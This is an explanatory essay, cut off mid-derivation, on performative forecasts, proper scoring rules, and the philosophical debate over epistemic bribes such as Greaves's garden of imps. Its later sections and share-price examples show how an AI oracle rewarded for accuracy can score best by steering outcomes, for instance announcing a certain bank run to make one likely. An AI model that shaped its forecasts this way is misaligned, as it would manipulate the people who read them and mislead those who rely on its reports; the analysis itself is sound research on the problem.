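# Scoring AI predictions without rewarding their consequences, and the link to epistemic non-consequentialism

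## Forecasts that change what they forecast, and two ways to value accuracy

A performative forecast is one that influences the outcome it predicts. Forecasts about people often do this because people read them and act on them, whereas forecasts of rain or a comet's return do not. An economist or a prediction-only AI system that is rewarded for accuracy can therefore earn the reward either by describing the world well or by pushing it towards outcomes that are easier to predict. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people whose beliefs affect what is true, and they disagree about whether a belief is rational if it gains accuracy by changing the world.

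Publishing a forecast can push the outcome towards it or away from it. Suppose a trusted AI system announces that a company's share price will probably fall this week. Some shareholders sell, their selling lowers the price, and the forecast comes true partly because the system published it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the stock market as an example of something a forecasting AI might influence. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued in 2003 that after traders at the Chicago Board Options Exchange took up a mathematical theory of option prices, trading came to resemble the theory's predictions more closely.

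Ortmann (2025), in *Performative Paternalism*, contrasts that case with one where the predictions had the opposite effect. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many epidemiological models predicted that cases would grow exponentially, but the actual growth was often only linear. Friedman and colleagues, who assessed the models in 2021, attributed the overestimates largely to people changing their behaviour in response to the published predictions. Such forecasts may have helped their readers greatly even though they scored badly. Ortmann also points out that the maker of any bad model can say it would have been right if nobody had listened, an excuse that is hard to check.

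The sociologist Robert Merton named the first pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), using a parable about a solvent bank whose depositors hear a rumour of insolvency, rush to withdraw their money, and so make the bank insolvent. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not alter its orbit. He called a forecast that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy". *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds the condition that at least some of the people involved must misread the order of causes. The depositors, for example, see the bank fail and conclude that it was insolvent all along. A good record of correct forecasts can mislead in the same way, because it looks the same whether the forecaster foresaw the events or helped to cause them.

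### When a published forecast can still come true

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any authoritative economic forecast would set off activity that invalidated it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Formal replies followed in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may lead voters to back the predicted winner or the underdog. All three concluded that a public prediction can change events and still come true if it already allows for its own effect.

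Suppose a forecaster reports a probability p that an event will happen. Let the response function f(p) be the probability of the event once p has been reported. For a comet, f(p) is the same whatever p is. For the share price, it might be f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, so the chance of a fall is 20% if the system reports 0% and 70% if it reports 100%. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after publication, which means that f(p) = p. The only fixed point in the share price example is p = 0.4, since the chance of a fall is 40% when the system reports 40%.

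A fixed point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the event's probability. Consider the gap f(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap is at least 0, because f(0) is a probability and cannot be negative. At p = 1 the gap is at most 0, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal 0 at some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p. For events with more than two outcomes, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the topological result used in the 1954 work.

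Continuity does not guarantee that only one such forecast exists. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a bank run, with f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts would be correct if printed, but the probability of a run would be 10%, 60% or 90% depending on which one the newspaper printed.

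A second condition rules this out. Suppose the absolute value of f's slope stays below some number L < 1, so moving the forecast by ten points always moves the event's probability by less than ten. If p and q were two different fixed points, the distance between f(p) and f(q) would equal the distance between p and q. The slope condition requires it to be smaller, so f can have at most one fixed point. The share-price function meets the condition because its slope is 0.5, but the bank-run function fails it because its slope is about 1.2 at p = 0.6.

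When f jumps, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a government that imposes social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 0.5. In this simplified example, the outbreak happens if and only if the government doesn't impose distancing. A forecast of 0.5 or less makes the outbreak certain and a higher forecast prevents it, so every possible forecast is wrong.

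How much this threatens the 1954 result depends on how people really react. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some authors, including Henshel, consider continuous reactions so unrealistic that the result rarely applies. Including the forecaster's own uncertainty about the audience in the function f partly addresses this objection. If the forecaster knows only that the government's threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6, with every value equally likely, then f falls gradually from 1 to 0 across that range instead of jumping, and 0.5 becomes a fixed point. This doesn't help a forecaster who knows where the threshold is. Jordan (1980) identified another obstacle in *On the predictability of economic events*, finding that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class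 of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In the distancing example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 0.5 or a number slightly above it. Outbreaks would then follow half the time, which matches the average forecast of about one half. Perdomo proves that, however abruptly people respond, a forecaster can always use data to efficiently find randomised predictions that pass a set of statistical tests chosen in advance. The coin-tossing forecaster would still fail a test that separated forecasts of exactly 0.5 from those just above it, so this guarantee is weaker than a fixed point, where the single published number is correct.

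### Paying for accuracy

So far the question has been whether a correct public forecast exists. Whether a forecaster has any reason to publish it is a separate matter, and depends on the reward. The usual reward is a proper scoring rule, a payment whose expected value is highest for an honest report, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. If honesty is the only way to get the highest expected value, the rule is strictly proper. The best-known example is the Brier penalty, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. (The quadratic score, which several of the papers on this subject use, is 1 minus twice the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no event, so the two create the same incentives.)

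Suppose first that f is flat and the event has probability q whatever anyone says. Write B(p, q) for the expected Brier penalty of reporting p:

B(p, q) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event itself is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q, so an honest forecast minimises the penalty.

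The computer scientist John McCarthy studied payments of this sort in a 1956 paper. McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and wants a payment rule that will make him report what he really thinks. Boeken and colleagues quote the 1956 paper's fourth assumption, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is the client. This assumption is harmless for weather. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without stating it.

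If the assumption fails, f(p) takes the place of q, and the expected penalty becomes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). Now both terms depend on the report. The forecaster can lower the first by matching the facts and the second by making the event more certain, and nothing ensures that one report does both. This is where the literature separates two meanings of a best forecast, using terms that Perdomo and colleagues introduced into machine learning in 2020. A forecast is performatively optimal if it has the best expected score when the forecast's effect on the outcome counts. Call such a forecast o. Then

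B(o, f(o)) ≤ B(p, f(p)) for every p.

A forecast is performatively stable if it has the best expected score against the outcomes that it produced itself, with those outcomes held fixed. Call it s. Then

B(s, f(s)) ≤ B(p, f(s)) for every p.

The two conditions differ only on the right-hand side. An optimal forecast has to beat each rival in the world that rival would have created, whereas a stable forecast only has to beat each rival in the world the stable forecast itself creates. Because the Brier penalty is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

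The share-price function shows how far the best-scoring report can be from the truth. At the function's fixed point of 0.4, the expected penalty is 0.24. If the system reports 0 instead, the chance of a fall drops to 0.2, and so does the expected penalty. The system therefore scores best by reporting no risk when the actual risk is one in five. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring report normally differs from the truth to some degree.

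Stable forecasts have a different weakness. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare them to echo chambers, since the data that a stable forecast generates never give a reason to abandon it, even if another forecast would have led to a far more predictable world. Perdomo proves that a predictor can pass every bounded test of calibration (agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies) and still have the worst expected squared error of all the available predictors. For example, suppose an event becomes certain if the forecast is above one half, impossible if it is below, and a coin toss if it is exactly one half. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 all match the event's resulting probability, but 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, while 0 and 1 have an error of zero.

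Stability has the practical advantage that a forecaster can test for it by collecting the outcomes and checking whether another forecast would have fitted them better. This test does not work for optimality, because the recorded outcomes do not show what would have happened after a different forecast.

### Accuracy as a result, or as an answer to the facts

The choice between the two depends on what accuracy is for. Epistemic consequentialism is the view that a belief is right or wrong depending on the epistemic good, usually accuracy, that results from holding it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* explains the view's appeal. Consequentialists can say that people should respect their evidence because doing so tends to produce accurate beliefs, so they need not treat the rule as a brute fact. Philosophers in this tradition often measure accuracy with the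 Brier score.

The standard objection to epistemic consequentialism is that it can favor holding an unsupported or false belief for the sake of gaining true ones. The philosopher Richard Fumerton imagined someone who has no evidence that God exists but believes it anyway, to improve the chance of a large grant from a religious funding agency. The grant would pay for research that would yield many true beliefs. The belief may therefore have excellent results, but most people would still call it irrational. Hilary Greaves's garden of imps example gives an exact version of this trade-off, in which holding one false belief makes other beliefs more accurate. Epistemic non-consequentialism is the view that at least some norms of belief do not depend on the consequences of holding the belief. On this view, the belief in God should be judged by the evidence and the facts as they stand, regardless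 of the grant.

Some positions fall in between, such as Isaac Levi's. He held that scientists should accept the hypothesis with the greatest expected epistemic value, a mixture of truth and informativeness, but he counted only the value of the acceptance itself, not of anything it might later cause. On his theory, a scientist should turn down a fruitful research project if joining it requires accepting the less likely and less informative of two hypotheses. Philosophers dispute whether a theory that ignores causal consequences counts as consequentialism. For scoring forecasts, the label matters less than the theory's structure, which shows that one can maximise expected accuracy without giving credit for what a belief causes.

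Performative optimality is a purely consequentialist standard, at least where accuracy on the forecast event is the only good in play. Performative stability is closer to Levi's view. The forecast's effect still matters because it helps settle the facts, but the forecaster gets no credit for it. The parallel with non-consequentialism is limited, because a norm of fitting the facts gives no guidance when the facts will fit whatever the forecaster says. The newspaper would be telling the truth about the bank whether it printed 0.9 or 0.1, though printing 0.9 would probably ruin the bank. Any reason to prefer 0.1 has to come from something other than fit with the facts.

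### Three separate choices

Anyone who designs a forecasting system has to decide what conditions its forecasts assume. Zezulka and Genin, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, discuss a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had always sent them straight to intensive care. That rating is correct if doctors carry on as before, but dangerously wrong if they respond to it by sending those patients home. To be right after publication, a forecaster would have to report a moderate risk and hope that doctors responded with a moderate level of care. Zezulka and Genin take this as a reason to estimate what would happen under each treatment instead of predicting what will actually happen. Another option is to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

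It is a different decision which effects count in the score. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a predictor's expected loss in a way that makes the choice visible. If r is the forecast already in force and p is a proposed replacement, then

B(p, f(p)) = B(p, f(r)) + [B(p, f(p)) − B(p, f(r))].

They call improvement in the first term "learning", because it means fitting outcomes that people can already observe, and improvement in the bracketed term "steering". In the share-price case, the current forecast is 0.4, and switching to 0 would raise the penalty on the existing outcomes from 0.24 to 0.4. But the switch also moves the market, which lowers the penalty by 0.2, to 0.2, so 0 scores better than 0.4. A scoring scheme that leaves out the bracketed term removes that gain.

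A careful scoring formula does not settle which effects can influence training. Suppose a company tries out ten candidate models, publishes each one's share-price forecasts for a year, and keeps the model with the lowest average penalty. None of the ten needs to calculate how readers will respond. If one happens to report risks of zero, and the market responds as above, that model will tend to beat an honest rival by 0.20 to 0.24, and the company will keep it. Consequence-blind predictors, which do not take the effects of a prediction into account when choosing what to predict, may therefore still steer outcomes, because the process that selects them may reward those effects.

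## Greaves's garden of imps: a false belief that buys accuracy

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves tests the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy. She does this by describing people whose beliefs change the facts. The paper is about accuracy-first epistemology, a research programme that treats accuracy as the fundamental epistemic good and tries to derive the norms of rational belief from it. Philosophers in this programme describe beliefs as credences, degrees of confidence from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Borrowing from decision theory, they suggest that a believer should compare credences by the accuracy she can expect from each, just as an investor compares investments by the money she can expect from each.

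Two of Greaves's cases involve a single proposition. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is given by the response function f(x) = 1 − x, which has one fixed point, at 0.5. In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will clear it is x, his chance of clearing it is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point.

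Greaves thinks that Alice must have a credence of 0.5, because no other credence matches the chance it produces. In the harder case, Leap, every credence Bob could have would match his chance, which suggests that any of them is reasonable. But his expected Brier penalty is B(x, x) = x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1. Bob will be exactly right if he is certain that he will make it or certain that he will fall, so someone who wants only accuracy should avoid any credence between 0 and 1.

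The third case caused the most trouble. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps. A child is playing on the grass in front of her, in plain view, and ten more are in a summerhouse nearby. The children can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with probability 1 − x/2. If she believes her eyes (x = 1), each has a 50% chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her (x = 0), all ten will come out. Denying what she sees would make her wrong about one child but exactly right about the other ten, which Greaves calls an epistemic bribe.

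### What the bribe is worth

Suppose Emily knows how the children behave, so her credence about each of the ten matches the chance that her own state of mind has produced. With n children in the summerhouse, her expected Brier penalty, summed over all the children, is

L(x) = B(x, 1) + n × B(1 − x/2, 1 − x/2)

= (1 − x)² + n(x/2)(1 − x/2).

For n = 10 this comes to 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which Konek and Levinstein also derive in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. If Emily is certain that there is a child in front of her, her expected penalty is 2.5, or 0.25 for each of ten predictions with a 50% chance. If she is certain that there isn't, her expected penalty is 1, all of it from being wrong about that child.

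The general formula can be rearranged as

L(x) = n/4 + (1 − n/4)(1 − x)².

The term (1 − x)² measures how far Emily's credence is from what she sees. If there are more than four children in the summerhouse (n > 4), its coefficient is negative, so her penalty falls as she moves away from the evidence, and her best credence is 0. With four children, her penalty is 1 for every value of x. With fewer than four, her best credence is 1, which matches what she sees.

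Konek and Levinstein point out that under some measures of accuracy, taking this particular bribe would not improve the overall score, but that for any measure, not just the Brier penalty, one can construct a case where taking some bribe would.

### Why evidential and causal rules agree

Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an action that is connected with the facts, so one might hope that the bribe pays only on one side of that dispute. Let c be Emily's present credences, let q be a set of credences she might adopt, and let I(q, w) be the Brier penalty for having q if w is the way the world is. The evidential version of epistemic decision theory ranks q by

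E(q) = Σ c(w | she adopts q) × I(q, w),

and the causal version by

C(q) = Σ c(w ‖ she adopts q) × I(q, w),

where each sum runs over all the possible worlds w. The single bar stands for Emily's confidence in w on learning that she adopts q. The double bar stands for her confidence that w would come about if she were to adopt q.

Konek and Levinstein illustrate the difference with an amnesiac who wakes up on a roof with a rifle, while government snipers prepare to shoot a despot in the square below. If she has the nerve to shoot, she is probably a vigilante whose plan the despot's guards have discovered, so her shooting would be evidence that the despot will survive. But her shot would raise the probability of a hit either way, from about 48% to 49% if the guards have taken precautions and from 99.9% to 99.98% if they haven't. If she wants the despot dead, she has an evidential reason not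 to shoot and a causal reason to shoot.

E and C are equal in Emily's case, because her credence affects whether the children come out and is also evidence about whether they will. Both equal 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest at x = 0. In Leap both equal x(1 − x), so Bob should be certain one way or the other. In Promotion both equal (1 − x)³ + x³, which is lowest at x = 0.5.

The two versions agree in the case Greaves describes, but they would disagree if Emily's credence were only a sign of what the children do. Suppose the children decide at breakfast, after a psychologist has told them what Emily will probably believe later. Denying that there is a child in front of her would still be good evidence that the others were coming, so under E she would still adopt that false belief. Under C she would believe that the child is there, because nothing she believes now can affect whether the others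 come.

### Two complaints about the consequentialist answer

Selim Berker argued in the same year as Greaves that trading of this kind is a mistake in principle. He says that whether someone should believe a proposition doesn't depend on whether the belief would lead to true beliefs about other propositions. He calls this the separateness of propositions, echoing John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons when it allows harm to one person for the sake of a larger total. Emily likewise sacrifices accuracy about the child she can see for greater total accuracy.

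Berker also discusses a patient who will recover from an illness if she believes she will, although her evidence is that 80% of people with the illness do not recover. Carr reports this example in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* and agrees that the patient has no epistemic duty to believe in her recovery. The case involves no trade-off between beliefs, since the belief improves only its own accuracy. A ban on trade-offs would therefore handle Imps but not cases like Leap.

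Caie, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, gives less weight to cases like the garden of imps, where a false belief improves overall accuracy. If a simple theory gives reasonable answers in most cases, he says, it is hard to know whether a strange answer in an unusual case is a counterexample or a discovery. His own objection is that credal consequentialism often fails to separate reasonable credences from unreasonable ones. To work out the causal formula, a believer needs opinions about how accurate she would be if she adopted each of the credences open to her. If she can't entertain some of the hypotheses relevant to a credence, and nothing else she believes rules them out, the expected penalty for that credence is undefined. Since there are infinitely many possible credences, it may be undefined for infinitely many of them.

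Caie then asks which options a believer may choose when infinitely many have no defined value. Forbidding all the undefined ones seems arbitrary, because if two options can't be compared, neither has been shown to be worse. A fairer method is to permit an option if it is permissible on at least one way of filling in the missing values. But when infinitely many values are missing, one way of filling them in gives every option a better alternative. Caie argues that all the options are permissible in that situation, since a person who has done nothing wrong must have some permissible choice and any cut-off would be ad hoc. The believer may therefore adopt any credence. One can resist some of these steps, but Caie thinks the remaining possibilities are that no credence is permissible or that none can be assessed, and neither would help anyone decide what to believe.

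This problem comes from judging each credence by what would happen if the believer adopted it. A rule that compares credences with the world without considering the effects of adopting them seems to avoid the problem. That is a reason, separate from the bribes, to be interested in such rules.

### Counting every proposition

The least disruptive way to save Emily from the bribe is to remain a consequentialist and measure accuracy better.

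Joyce and Weatherson (2019) argue in *Accuracy and the Imps* that Greaves counted the wrong propositions. Emily's credences about the eleven children commit her to credences about every combination of them. One such combination is that the visible child is there if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes that the child she sees is there, this proposition has a chance of 0.5, which matches her credence. If she takes the bribe, the proposition is certain to be true, but she is certain that it is false. The bribe makes her more accurate about other combinations. For example, she becomes correctly certain that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, which would otherwise have a chance of only 0.25.

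Joyce and Weatherson list the 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outside and who isn't. They prove that averaging the Brier penalty over every proposition built from these descriptions gives the same ranking as summing it over the descriptions themselves. The sum is 1023/1024 if Emily believes that the child she sees is there, and 2 if she denies it. Denying it makes her certain of one complete description that is false, so she is completely wrong about half of all the propositions. No coherent credences (ones that obey the laws of probability) can score worse. The result doesn't depend on the number of children, and it holds for many other scoring rules too.

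Their case for counting everything can also be made with a weather forecast, without mind-reading children. Ankita predicts that one storm will arrive this week, with a 75% chance of rain on Wednesday and a 25% chance on Thursday. Bojan predicts no rain on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Ankita's penalty is 1.125 (0.5625 for each of the two days) and Bojan's is 1, so Bojan wins even though only Ankita knew that a storm was coming. If we also score whether it will rain on either day, Ankita's total stays at 1.125 and Bojan's rises to 2.

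Joyce and Weatherson use the same pair of forecasters against Berker. Suppose Bojan gives a credence of 0.4 to rain next week and 0.4 to no rain. His average penalty is 0.26 whether or not it rains, and it would be 0.25 if he changed both credences to 0.5. The change would make one of the credences worse, so under Berker's principle Bojan could refuse it. Joyce and Weatherson think he should accept it, and they suspect the principle would undermine every argument for having coherent credences.

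Berker's supporters have some room to reply, because Bojan becomes more accurate by adopting credences that fit the facts better, whereas Emily does so by changing the facts. Joyce and Weatherson draw a similar line. They want to defend having the credences that best track the truth now, not making oneself inaccurate today in order to be more accurate tomorrow.

They also acknowledge that their theorem rules out becoming certain of a complete description that is false, but not smaller departures from the evidence. They imagine that Ankita correctly gives one proposition a credence of 0.9 and another a credence of 0.5. If she raises the first to 0.91, the second becomes certain to be true. Her overall accuracy still improves when every proposition is counted.

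Smaller bribes also pay in the original garden. Suppose Emily's credence in the visible child is x, her credence in each of the others matches its chance of 1 − x/2, and she treats the children as independent. Write u for (1 − x)². Her expected penalty, summed over the complete descriptions, is then

T(x) = 1 − (1 − 2u) × ((1 + u)/2)ⁿ.

With n = 10, Emily's expected inaccuracy on the fuller measure is 0.999 if she is certain that the child she sees is there (x = 1) and 2 if she is certain that no child is there (x = 0), as Joyce and Weatherson calculate. But it falls to 0.994 if x = 0.4. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best departure from the evidence as u = (n − 2)/(2n + 2), which is positive when n > 2. On this measure, Emily never does best by being certain that no child is there, but she does better by departing from the evidence once there are three children in the summerhouse,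 compared with five on Greaves's measure.

The gain at x = 0.4 is small because honesty about the visible child has little effect on the penalty when so many propositions count equally. Someone who knew nothing about the eleven children and gave each a credence of 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.9995. A clear view of one child would lower it only to 0.9990. One could give the simple propositions more weight, but enough extra weight would bring back the bribe as Greaves described it. Better measurement makes some bribes unattractive, but we would still need to explain what is wrong with taking one.

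### Judging the belief instead of the act of adopting it

Konek and Levinstein accept that the bribe would make Emily more accurate but deny that this makes taking it epistemically rational. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes. Actions are good when they make the world match what we want, whereas beliefs are good when they match the world. If God's belief that there was light caused there to be light, Konek and Levinstein say, the belief would be good once the light existed, but not because it had caused the light.

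They therefore use two formulas. The act of adopting q gets the causal formula C. The belief state q itself gets

N(q) = Σ c(w) × I(q, w),

where the believer uses her credences about how the world is and leaves out what adopting q would do to it. This formula has the same form as Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice from 1954, which applies only if the options don't affect the probabilities of the relevant facts. For ordinary actions the restriction matters. Someone who wants dinner but would prefer not to pay for gas could reason that, whether or not she is going to eat well tonight, she is better off leaving the oven off. For beliefs, Konek and Levinstein argue, leaving out the effects is correct, because effects aren't what make a belief good.

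The two formulas give the bribed state very different expected penalties. Suppose that Emily has a credence of 1 in the child she sees and 0.5 in each of the other ten. Her expected penalty is then 2.5 under either formula. The bribed state, with a credence of 0 for the visible child and 1 for each of the others, has an expected penalty of 1 under C. Under N the penalty is 6, with 1 for the visible child and 0.5 for each of the ten others, because they still have only an even chance of coming out. No state scores better than her own under N, so she has no epistemic reason to change.

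Things get more complicated once Emily has taken the bribe. She is now certain that there is no child in front of her, so if she evaluates her beliefs by her own credences she will conclude that they are perfect. Any coherent believer would reach the same conclusion about her own credences, because the Brier penalty is strictly proper. Konek and Levinstein therefore add a principle they call Deference to Chance. If a believer's evidence settles the chances and her credences disagree with them, she should estimate accuracy by the chances. Let ch(w | x) be the chance of w, given her evidence and the fact that her credence is x. The rule for a person who already has that credence becomes

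S(q) = Σ ch(w | x) × I(q, w),

and she is epistemically irrational if some other state has a lower S than her own.

Once Emily has taken the bribe, her own state has a penalty of 1 under S. Certainty about all eleven children would have a penalty of zero, so she is irrational, because different beliefs would better fit how things now are. She couldn't get that zero penalty by adopting those beliefs, however. If she did, the ten children would each have only an even chance of coming out, and her penalty would be 5. S also ranks the honest state below the bribed one while she is in the bribed state, since credences of 0.5 in ten children who are certain to come out would have a penalty of 2.5.

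In Leap, S(q) equals (q − x)² + x(1 − x), which is lowest when q = x, so Bob is rational whatever his credence. Alice is rational only at 0.5, since with any other credence x she ought to prefer 1 − x. The performatively optimal credences are those that rank best as acts under C, and the performatively stable ones are those that no other state beats under S. Konek and Levinstein accept that sometimes no credence is stable. If Alice's boss is certain to promote her when her credence is below 0.5, and certain not to otherwise, every credence is irrational for her. They attribute this to the way the world is, and think a theory of rationality can't be expected to prevent it.

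They have a good argument that C isn't a measure of epistemic rationality. One can calculate the expected accuracy of building the Large Hadron Collider or reading one's sister's diary, but nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to do either. They also imagine that Emily has two mental switches, either of which would make her certain that no child is in front of her. If she flips the first, the summerhouse children come out as before, but if she flips the second, they come out only half the time. She ends up with the same belief either way, so a formula that rates only one of the switches as acceptable is evaluating what she does to herself rather than what she believes.

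Deference to Chance is a weaker part of the account. Konek and Levinstein justify it with Richard Pettigrew's argument that estimates which disagree with the known chances are worse according to every chance function the evidence allows. But they admit that the principle would give the wrong answer if someone were bribed to hold false beliefs about the chances themselves. They call it an improvement for the cases at hand, not a fully general rule. The principle also makes the verdict against Emily depend largely on her evidence, because her own credences after the bribe would support a verdict in her favor.

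### Does ignoring the effects still count as aiming at accuracy?

Carr agrees that a rational believer should turn the bribe down, but thinks that saying so means giving up the original idea. Her main example, Handstand, has the same structure as Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Before hearing this, you gave success a probability of 0.5 conditional on your chance equaling your credence. Conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence, therefore requires a credence of 0.5 now. Under E and C, you should be certain of success or certain of failure.

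Carr gives three reasons for thinking that the evidence allows a credence of 0.5. You may have good evidence, perhaps from watching yourself or from a brain scan, that you are the kind of person who stays uncertain in such situations. The teacher's information is also symmetrical between success and failure, and a credence of 0.5 reflects that. Finally, it would be odd if one body of evidence supported complete confidence in success and in failure but nothing in between.

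The formula N, evaluated with the credences you would have after conditionalizing, gives 0.5 as the best answer. Carr calls what N measures nonconsequentialist expected accuracy, and points out that philosophers had used it for years in arguments for conditionalization, usually calling it just "expected accuracy." She doubts that it is an expected accuracy. If you already know what a quantity will be, its expected value should be that value. You know that if you become certain you will succeed, you will succeed and your penalty will be zero. Yet N gives that certainty an expected penalty of 0.5, because it counts the worlds where you fail, even though you aren't certain of success in any of them.

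According to Carr, N therefore evaluates a mathematical function from propositions to numbers, which can be compared with the truth in any world, whether or not anyone there has those credences. This may be sensible to evaluate, but the aim of having accurate beliefs doesn't explain why. She concludes that rules which ignore a belief's effects need their own justification. Until they have one, an argument that conditionalization minimises N doesn't explain why anyone should conditionalize.

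She also shows that the rule can favor strange states of mind. Suppose you gave a probability of 0.5 to becoming certain of some proposition, and you are now certain of it. If you are also certain that you have become certain, that second belief is sure to be right. But N, with your earlier credences, gives it a penalty of 0.5, compared with only 0.25 for remaining undecided about what you believe. In some such cases, the rule allows a person to be certain of something and also certain that she doesn't believe it. Carr would still keep it, since the alternative conflicts with conditionalization and sometimes with coherence, but she thinks the rule's defenders have yet to explain it.

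Konek and Levinstein reply that their approach does treat good beliefs as a means to accuracy, provided one gets accuracy in the right way. They compare it to buying a birthday present. Giving your partner socks along with a pill that makes her want socks would guarantee that the gift matches her wishes. Paying attention to what she wants is less reliable, but it is the better way to choose a present. Similarly, we should fit our beliefs to the world rather than change the world to fit our beliefs.

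The comparison makes Konek and Levinstein's view attractive, but accepting it also seems to mean conceding Carr's main point. If the only goal were a match between gift and wishes, the pill would be an excellent idea. We object to it because we care how the match comes about, and that concern isn't part of the goal of matching. Konek and Levinstein call their view consequentialist and Caie calls it non-consequentialist, but either way, the requirement that beliefs follow the facts is an extra commitment, and it is the reason to reject the bribe.

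Their view and Carr's also differ in Leap, as the table shows. Once Bob is certain of success, nothing is wrong with his beliefs, so he is not at fault under S, even if he had no reason to become so confident. He can be at fault under N, because it compares his new credence with the one his earlier credences supported.

| Way of evaluating credences | Best credence in the visible child (Imps, n = 10) | Acceptable credences in Leap |
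|---|---|---|
| E or C, counting the eleven simple propositions | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| E or C, counting every proposition | about 0.4 | 0 or 1 |
| S, the rule of Konek and Levinstein | 1 | any |
| N with the credences that earlier evidence supports, as Carr discusses it | 1 | the credence that evidence supports |

### Taking the bribe

In *Making Things Right* (2018), Pettigrew defends accuracy-first epistemology by accepting the consequentialist verdict instead of changing the theory to avoid it. There is a reasonable case for this. The accuracy arguments for norms such as conditionalization assumed that a person's credences don't influence the facts they are about. That assumption holds almost everywhere, so we should expect our intuitions to strongly favour following the evidence, and to mislead us in Greaves's garden, where the children read minds. Caie's remark about counterexamples and discoveries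 also supports accepting the verdict.

Accepting the verdict keeps the theory simple, but it means accepting more than Emily's bribe. Caie found in 2013 that consistently pursuing accuracy can require incoherent credences. In Carr's version of his argument, you will do a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is no more than 0.5. The best coherent option is to give 0.5 to success and 0.5 to failure, in which case you succeed and the total penalty is 0.5. If you give 0.5 to success and 0 to failure, you also succeed, but the penalty is only 0.25. Someone who cares only about the accuracy of her beliefs should therefore choose credences that add up to one half, even though she knows that she must either succeed or fail.

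## A bank-run forecast rewarded by a proper scoring rule

Emily's false belief improved her overall accuracy only because ten other children were waiting in the summerhouse. In Greaves's two cases about a single proposition, the most accurate credence was also a correct one (0.5 for Alice, and 0 or 1 for Bob). Oesterheld and colleagues noticed this limit in Greaves's examples and showed that a false report can score better than a correct one even when it concerns a single yes-or-no event. Their interest is practical because some AI safety researchers have proposed building oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and a proper scoring rule seems like the natural reward for one. They examine what an expert, human or machine, would report to maximise such a reward if it knew how its audience would respond.

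### The best-scoring report

In their main example, the newspaper's AI publishes the probability p of a bank run, and the response function is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose the AI's reward depends on the Brier penalty. Write V(p) for the expected penalty of reporting p, counting the report's effect on depositors:

V(p) = (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p))

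= p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p).

For each of six possible reports, the table gives the two penalties in the first line, one for the gap and one for the event's own uncertainty.

| Report | Chance of a run after the report | Penalty for the gap | Penalty for uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.007 | 0.074 | 0.081 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
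| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The AI's best report is p = 1. The newspaper then announces that a run is certain, which raises the chance of one to 94.6%, and the AI's expected penalty is 0.054, lower than at any of the three correct forecasts. No report between those in the table does better, because the expected penalty V rises from its low point near p = 0.03 to a peak near p = 0.52, then falls until p = 1.

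The slope of V shows why the correct forecasts lose. Differentiating gives

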